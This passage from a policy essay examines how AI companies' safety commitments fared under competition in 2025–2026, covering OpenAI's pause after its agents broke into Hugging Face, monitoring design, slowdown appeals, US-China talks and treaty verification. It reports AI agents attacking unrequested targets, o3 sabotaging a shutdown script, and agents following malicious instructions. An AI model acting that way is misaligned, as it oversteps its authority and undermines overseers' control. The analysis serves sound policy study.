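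After readers questioned the wording, Anthropic said in April that it could pause whenever it saw fit. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* goes a little further, saying the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its formal promises do not cover. The decision remains with the same executives who must weigh the loss of customers.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bars the company from releasing a model rated High in a dangerous field until safeguards reduce the risk sufficiently. If a model reaches Critical, the company must halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, Critical means, for example, that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

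The framework of April 2025 also allows for exceptions. If another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, on four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
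- It must keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this OpenAI clause. Its conditions make it stricter than Anthropic's old footnote, which did not require Anthropic to keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions. The fourth condition, that its safeguards stay stronger than a rival's, also ties the standard to the developer with the weakest safeguards. If three companies each promise only to be safer than the least careful developer, all three can weaken their safeguards when that developer does, without breaking their promises.

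OpenAI did not cite the clause when it explained its pause in August 2026. The clause may be useful to the company mostly as insurance. So far, it is better evidence that OpenAI fears competition than that competition has removed any safeguard.

Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that, under the same revision, OpenAI would stop specifically evaluating its models' power to persuade, although recent ones had already reached "medium" risk. Under the new framework, OpenAI tracks an ability only if it meets several criteria, including that it could cause severe harm that is immediate or impossible to repair. Persuasion fits badly because its effects build up gradually, which would be true even if OpenAI had no rivals.

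OpenAI had dropped manipulation from its voluntary framework, but regulation later brought the subject back. The company's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI says focuses on specific regulatory obligations, lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference, among the risks the company assesses.

### Reports of shorter tests

The Decoder noted that OpenAI revised its framework shortly after reports that it had cut its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. In the best known of these reports, published on 11 April 2025, people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups now had days to examine some models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. One tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through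 automation.

Both accounts may be right. An automated test can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, and a developer that tests throughout training needs less time at the end. If a new model differs little from the last one, testers can also concentrate on the differences. OpenAI's framework combines automated tests with occasional deeper studies that check whether the automated results are reliable. OpenAI says it does this because it releases models more often. The design is sensible if the deeper studies happen before a dangerous model comes out.

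A deadline can also make tests worse. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late and found that the extra time had produced better results. It then doubled the interval between rounds to six months to give its staff more time to draw out what a model could do. They must test sooner if a model's effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, grows fourfold.

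AI capabilities can change considerably in six months. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 27 per cent of a set of hacking exercises in August 2025, and its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76 per cent in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI responded by planning as though every new model could reach its "High" level of cyber security risk. A company that plans this way can start work on safeguards before testing is complete, which reduces the safety lost by testing quickly.

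To find out whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, researchers may have to watch volunteers work in a laboratory for weeks or months, and automation does little to speed this up. Anthropic (2026) supported a large trial of this kind and found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. If developers keep releasing models faster than laboratories can study them, they will have to decide on safeguards without the best evidence.

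### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training between July and September 2026, and OpenAI shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI explained one of these decisions in detail on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

Two events triggered the pause. During an internal cyber test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI also announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra, another unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that Astra had no part in the break-in.

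OpenAI stopped different kinds of work for different lengths of time:

- Straight after the break-in it stopped running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It restored a limited form of code execution fairly quickly and reviewed the other work case by case.
- It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
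- It put its largest planned run of this kind on hold. The run had not started by 18 August, and OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs first.
- Many Astra experiments remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems. Safety and alignment experiments were first in line.

Whether OpenAI followed its own framework is debatable. It had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, yet some Astra training continued under the new controls. The company could argue that it simply had not ruled out the Critical level and that the controls were the safeguards, but it decided both points itself. OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than the current framework, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that a new version was coming.

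The incident also showed that OpenAI's monitoring had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. The monitoring had concentrated on internal use of its frontier models and on their largest training runs. Under the new system, small detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the run unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

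OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the compute a model uses for the monitored work. A developer that could not get more chips would therefore have to devote about a sixth of its compute for that work to monitoring. Part of the compute for monitoring is needed again for every run.

OpenAI's two-week pause was short compared with the national lead that American officials want to protect. If the best Chinese models trail by seven months, the pause would use up about a fifteenth of that lead. The delay to the largest run may have been a bigger setback, and an American competitor only a few weeks behind would have gained a lot from even a short stop. OpenAI paused anyway, which is good evidence that competition does not always keep companies from pausing. It is weaker evidence that safety promises change what companies do, because OpenAI acted after a public break-in and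 could have expected serious legal and political trouble for continuing.

### The British and American institutes

Companies run most safety tests themselves, but Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute in late 2023 to test frontier models for their governments. Both have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

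The British government said that its institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It added a team to study criminal misuse. After the change, the institute still worked on the dangers that AI researchers usually mean by safety. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million programme with partners to fund alignment research, and it continued to test safeguards, including in its work on Fable 5.

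In the United States the new name came with a larger change of purpose. The Commerce Department told CAISI to focus on what it called demonstrable risks, such as those involving cyber security, biological security and chemical weapons. It also told CAISI to assess foreign AI systems and resist foreign regulation that burdened American companies. After evaluating DeepSeek's models, CAISI reported in September 2025 that software agents built on them were far more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. This was useful safety research, but it also served the government's aim of persuading customers to buy American products.

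Britain gave the task force that became its AI safety institute £100 million in 2023, while Congress provided about $10 million for the American institute in the 2024 fiscal year. These early budgets show only that the United States, which has most of the frontier developers, began with the smaller institute.

Under the security label, the institutes therefore dropped some topics, chiefly bias and fairness, and kept those closest to weapons and crime. Britain's institute still works on alignment, which is less evident in CAISI's published mandate. There is little sign that the new names brought more funding. Government access to models grew in 2026, when Anthropic promised CAISI's parent department earlier access to its models and OpenAI showed the government GPT-5.6 before release. But officials obtained those concessions through the export order and the review surrounding it, and a body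 called a safety institute could have used the same powers.

An institute that depends on security arguments also has a weaker claim to examine risks of no military interest, such as models that manipulate voters or give biased medical advice, even though these models can do a great deal of harm.

### How to measure safety effort

No single figure shows how much safety work a company does. The table sets out the main candidates.

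| Measure | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Length of testing | About six months for GPT-4, days for some later models | Depends on who counts and on when testing began, and ignores automation |
| Staff | Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to need 5 to 10 per cent of employees | Counts security staff, many of whom would protect trade secrets anyway |
| Compute | About 20 per cent extra for OpenAI's monitoring | A company estimate that varies widely between tasks |
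| Independent ratings | A C+ for Anthropic and a C for OpenAI in a 2025 index | Relies heavily on what companies publish |
| Expert surveys | 272 experts rated the dangers of competition | Records opinions, not conduct |

Length of testing is the easiest of these to understand and probably the most misleading. It doesn't show whether testers saw the final model, had access to the version without safeguards, or could delay the release if they found a problem. It also would not have reflected the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test, before any release.

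The compute a company uses for safety work is better evidence of its commitment than the compute it promises, because chips are expensive and the company has to take them from other work. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20 per cent of the compute it had then secured to aligning superintelligent systems. Less than a year later it had disbanded the team responsible for that work. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, said when he resigned that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

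The ratings come from the Future of Life Institute, which asked independent experts to grade the companies in July 2025. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, but that does not make the experts' grades wrong. A more serious problem is that a rating that gives credit for disclosure could rise even if a company's models became no safer. This could happen with Anthropic, which rewrote its safety commitments in February 2026 to promise less action and more disclosure.

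Companies seldom publish the information that would be most useful, such as how often a test delayed a release, how long the delay lasted and who decided to end it. OpenAI's account of August comes closer to providing this than most policy documents do.

### Commercial or military pressure

Competition has changed what AI companies promise about safety, but the evidence that it has shortened their safety work is more mixed. Whether commercial or military competition is responsible is harder still to determine, because office workers and armed forces use the same models, and a technical lead attracts customers, investors and military leaders alike.

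The companies' stated reasons are mostly commercial. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, identifies the collective action problem among developers as the main justification for Anthropic's rewrite. Anthropic's announcement also mentions uncertain test results, a political climate hostile to regulation and safeguards that no company could build alone, but not military rivalry. OpenAI's clause refers to "another frontier AI developer", which could just as well be a US competitor as a Chinese one.

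Stated reasons are only moderately reliable, so the order of events also matters. Reports that OpenAI had shortened its tests came out before the Pentagon signed agreements with the main AI companies in the summer of 2025, and the Financial Times linked the shorter tests to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. The size of the national lead supports this explanation. A company has no need to cut a test from months to days to stay ahead of foreign rivals seven months behind, but it does if it is worried that a competitor will launch next week.

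Anthropic's rewritten safety policy took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Dario Amodei his ultimatum over limits on military use. Nothing in the documents shows that pressure from the Pentagon influenced the rewrite, although the timing invites suspicion of a concession. Anthropic published a long new policy, a set of goals and a first risk report together, which it could hardly have prepared in response to one meeting. Anthropic also left the two disputed limits unchanged, and two days later Amodei refused to give them up. But pressure from the Pentagon may have been building for months, so the dates do not rule out an influence.

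Military and national rivalry probably had more effect through government policy. A rule that bound every developer could solve the problem Anthropic describes, because none would lose ground by obeying it. Anthropic complains that American policy has instead moved towards competitiveness and growth, and politicians have often used the race with China to argue against such rules. On this account, national rivalry helps to block regulation, the usual remedy when commercial rivalry pushes companies to cut safety work. Other factors also stand in the way of regulation, since companies lobby against it for their own reasons and Congress was slow to regulate technology long before anyone worried about Chinese AI.

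National security concerns have sometimes favored stronger safeguards. The two abilities that most often trigger company safeguards, helping with biological weapons and with cyberattacks, also worry governments for security reasons. Anthropic cites a RAND report which concluded that security good enough to stop the most capable foreign spies is not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. In 2025 Anthropic expected to require protection against theft by states for its most dangerous models. In 2026 it moved that standard into its recommendations for the industry and promised ambitious research on security instead. A government that believed frontier models would decide wars would have good reason to help companies reach that standard.

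Expert ratings of AI risk do not separate competition between companies from competition between states either. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years. "Competitive dynamics" tied for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the experts gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths. But the researchers defined it as a race among "AI developers or state-like actors" for "strategic or economic advantage", so the ratings do not show whether experts were more worried about companies such as OpenAI and Google or about the United States and China.

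Internal records, such as emails and board papers from the weeks before a release, could provide better evidence by showing whether managers who shortened a test were discussing a competitor's product, a defence contract or China. Courts and congressional committees can demand these records, and the lawsuit over Claude has already made public some of the correspondence between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

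## The 2026 calls to slow down and the US-China talks

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause because it did not want to stop alone. From July, many people in the industry, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked governments to help everyone slow down together. President Trump refused, but that autumn he agreed to talks with China about the dangers of AI.

### The employees' letter of July

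On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies published a statement called Pacing the Frontier. Two nonprofit groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported it, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. The software developer Simon Willison later reported 1,324 signatures. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed.

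The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning AI research done by AI systems. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, a point Zvi Mowshowitz stressed when he endorsed the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. The signers did not say what the limits should be, who would enforce them or what to do if China refused.

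Those calling for a slowdown responded to the fear of China by seeking to make the effort international. They accepted that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, a situation that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared to a prisoner's dilemma.

Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, tried to turn the request into policy. They were unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm, but thought the government should prepare for it. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which they wrote with colleagues, suggests defining the point at which automated research becomes dangerous. If a company passed that point, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely.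 The paper also recommends better technology for verifying agreements, and a longer American lead over China to gain time and bargaining power. A policy of extending that lead could give China a reason to distrust any agreement.

### Amodei's essay of September

On 12 September Amodei went further and called for an immediate slowdown, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's forecast, but a similar failure had already happened on a smaller scale.

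Amodei thought that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Companies would keep training models but would take enough time to align and safeguard them. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
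2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit them too, and Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Supporting the rest of the plan committed them to little, because limits on speed would need an agreement that did not exist.

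Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. To prevent this, he supports measures including restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft and action against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that he also describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

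The same column objects that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. If American developers took a year longer to reach some dangerous ability, and Chinese developers stayed on their present course seven months behind, China would reach it five months before the United States. The United States could therefore slow down by a year and stay ahead only if China also slowed down or the American lead grew. Chip controls might lengthen the lead, but in the model of Roussel and colleagues, the state that is behind stops racing only when its fear of losing control is strong enough. The columnist therefore thinks Amodei should have written more than one sentence about sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing.

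In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants the US government to seek cooperation with China while keeping its export controls. By then outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic.

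### Trump's reply, Beijing's reply and the White House accord

Trump answered within days that "whoever wins AI, wins". According to the New Indian Express column, he called fear of AI a hoax and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The companies' motives are fair to suspect, since rules that established developers can afford may keep out newcomers, but we can't judge from those motives whether the danger is real.

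Chinese reactions were hostile too. Romero reports that Beijing dismissed Amodei's plan as a "Cold War playbook", and that the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep American dominance. The plan paired the slowdown with chip controls, which made that reading easy. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. It proposes that Washington use the threat of "throttling" as leverage for a deal that binds both sides.

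On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei sees it as support for steps like his embedded evaluators. The reported terms do not limit how fast a company may develop AI, so Trump could sign without giving up his view of the race.

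### The argument against disarming alone

On 23 September, hours before President Xi was due in the United States, the Pentagon's chief digital intelligence officer, Cameron Stanley, rejected a slowdown. "Unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach," he said, according to MeriTalk. He added that the American technology industry was ahead and would stay ahead.

Stanley left most of his reasoning unstated. Harvard students who defended the administration's AI strategy in a debate that March supplied some of it, according to the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

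1. The United States leads in AI.
2. Losing the lead would put the country in grave danger.
3. If the United States slowed down, China would not.
4. China would then overtake it before the extra safety work had paid off.
5. The danger of falling behind is greater than the danger of going too fast.

By most measures the United States leads China in AI, but not by much. It is much less certain that losing this lead would be disastrous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics matter too. James Fearon's argument that even AGI would not let a state safely disarm a nuclear power is another reason to doubt that losing the lead would be disastrous.

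China would probably keep developing AI during a pause that placed no requirements on it. How much ground the United States lost would then depend on how long the pause lasted and whether Chinese developers slowed down because they had no new American models to copy.

The hardest part is comparing the danger that China gains the upper hand with the danger that American developers lose control of their own systems or release something that criminals can misuse. Nobody can measure either danger well. The students on the other side of the debate replied that speed alone does not make a country safer, since it also needs institutions that can govern what it builds. Stanley accepted that any technology carries risks, but he did not weigh them against the risk of falling behind.

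Calling a slowdown "disarmament" is also misleading, because the armed forces would keep every model they already had. Stanley said that up to two million people a week used GenAI.mil, and they could keep using it.

Even if all five premises are true, they count only against a pause by the United States alone. In a verified mutual pause, China would also slow down, and inspectors would warn Washington if China cheated. Few of the people Stanley was answering had proposed anything other than a mutual pause. The employees asked for an international effort, and Amodei wanted to protect the American lead. Senator Bernie Sanders came closest to proposing a unilateral pause. His bill, introduced the same day, would halt advanced AI development until safeguards are in place, but he had also urged Trump and Xi to negotiate an international agreement. To reject a mutual pause, Stanley would have to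 show that China would not agree to one or that nobody could verify it.

### The US-China dialogue

Two days after Stanley spoke, the White House announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was to meet by November. The two governments would also set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

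Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda in a speech in New York shortly before the two presidents met again. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* reported that the meeting was meant to advance the dialogue. The leaders did discuss AI, but no separate session of the dialogue appears to have been reported by early December, and it is unclear whether the governments count the Shenzhen meeting as the session they had promised.

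Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of this from the interview. He said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. The broader version would require a person to take part each time a drone chose a target, while the narrower one would let a general approve an offensive and leave the drones to choose the targets.

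Neither version appeared in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which reported only that Xi had told Trump the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

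Both governments are still competing. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American developers needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he added that "we have to watch it".

The incident channel could be useful even between determined rivals. If runaway American agents had broken into a Chinese hospital instead of Hugging Face, officials in Beijing might have taken it for a deliberate attack, and a prompt warning could have corrected them. But a government can't warn of an incident it doesn't know about, and OpenAI says it took about a week to work out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

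### Earlier statements on military AI

US and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 for a first round of talks on AI. On 16 November that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. In *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, the newsletter writer Bill Bishop treats both steps as a foundation for regular talks on dangers that neither country can avoid alone.

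Both governments put the nuclear statement in writing, which they did not do with the Shenzhen understanding. It provides for no inspections, and both probably gave up little by agreeing to it, because neither was known to want a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It also leaves open how far a president may rely on AI that interprets radar or satellite data. A president with ten minutes to act on a false warning from such a system would still formally be in control.

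Broader international efforts have lost support. Since 2023 governments have held summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which produce non-binding texts. At The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed blueprint, including the United States but not China. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of 20 principles, and the United States and China both declined. A binding agreement looks distant if the two leading military powers will not endorse a non-binding one, but the November talks suggest they may prefer to deal with each other directly.

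### What inspectors could verify

Verification is easiest for things that are large, rare and hard to move. The table shows how this applies to the main targets of a possible agreement.

| Target | What inspectors could check | What could escape them |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Factory output, sales records and serial numbers | Smuggled chips and secret production |
| Data centres | Satellite images, power supply, cooling and visits | Small or scattered sites, and what the chips are computing |
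| Large training runs | Records from the chips, and repeats of parts of the run | Runs on undeclared chips |
| Fine-tuning and distillation | Company records | Most small runs, which need few chips |
| The pace at which AI improves AI | Reports from evaluators inside companies | Almost everything visible only to insiders |
| Human control of weapons | Designs, manuals and exercises | A change to the software after the inspection |

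A training run on 100,000 H100-class chips needs roughly 150 megawatts, about as much as 125,000 American homes, so a state would struggle to hide the building. But nobody can tell from outside whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The New Indian Express column compares this with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but left out underground tests, which were harder to detect. The columnist also rejects Amodei's comparison of a speed limit on self-improving AI with the Cold War limits on missiles, because satellites can't measure a rate of improvement the way they could count missiles.

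In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to check what AI models data centres were training. Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they were training. The chips' owner would keep records of the training, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to check that the records and fingerprints matched. Inspectors would also track advanced chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could stockpile them secretly.

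Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a country declares one million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent, for a forbidden run. If the fingerprints are reliable, inspecting 300 chips at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 10,000 (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But these inspections cannot detect a run on chips the country never declared. This is a serious weakness, because smugglers probably took far more than 10,000 AI chips into China in 2024 alone.

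Better algorithms also shrink the training runs that inspectors have to find. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 35,000 in a year. An agreement would have to lower its limits regularly, and smaller runs are easier to hide.

### The case against AI arms control

Unlike Stanley, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue against a mutual agreement, in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. In their view, arms control works by counting and capping weapons, while AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. They maintain that computing time, model parameters and engineering talent cannot be inspected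 or capped.

They expect China to cheat on a treaty. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey it, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not have to. As precedents, they cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's record during the Cold War. They also argue that because China is behind, it would gain by slowing the United States while it sped up. They instead want the United States to deny China chips, cloud access, software and talent, and to go "as quickly as possible".

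Their point about general-purpose models is a strong objection to banning particular uses, but a weaker one to limiting the largest training runs, which need equipment that few civilians use in such quantities. They also want strict controls on rented computing and on chips "already in the wild". To enforce these, the US government would have to find out where chips are and who is using them. Treaty inspectors would need much of the same information. Export controls do not require China's consent, but a treaty could give inspectors access to Chinese sites that American officials cannot enter today.

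The history is more mixed than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. The United States later accused Russia of breaking the treaty and withdrew in 2019, but the treaty had removed a class of weapons from Europe for more than two decades.

Dodge and Hochberg also cite evidence against hurrying. In tests by Palisade Research, a safety research group, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when told to allow the shutdown. Denying chips to China would not prevent such behaviour in American models.

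Researchers who work on verification do not claim that the tools are ready. Shavit's scheme needs secure features that most installed chips lack, and Fist and colleagues recommend speeding up work on verification because much of it remains to be done. Signing a strict mutual pause today would therefore be risky. But the case for developing the tools doesn't depend on trusting China, because they are meant to let governments that distrust each other make an agreement.

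### Deterrence by sabotage

A 2025 proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, a name that recalls the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, would not rely on trust or a treaty. If one state raced to build superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project for fear that the state would dominate them or lose control of the system and cause a disaster. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that corrupt a training run. If those failed, they could attack power supplies or bomb the data centres. A state that expected this would have little reason to start the project.

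Supporters think this threat already exists to some extent, because data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide. States could make it more stable by telling each other what would provoke an attack and building data centres away from cities.

The main objection is that nobody can say clearly when a dash has begun. A nuclear attack is a distinct event, while AI research advances gradually in the same data centres that serve ordinary customers. A government that acts too early may start a war over a commercial product, but if it waits for certainty, it may act too late. Uncertainty also gives the most suspicious officials more influence. Karl Mueller's warning that leaders may attack out of fear of a capability that does not exist is especially relevant here, since the proposal makes such an attack part of normal policy.

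A developer could also copy its model to many sites, or move it underground, so that sabotage would only cause a delay. A government would need good intelligence about its rival's training runs before it could sensibly threaten them. Inspections could provide some of that intelligence, so a working verification system would be valuable even to governments that prefer threats to treaties.
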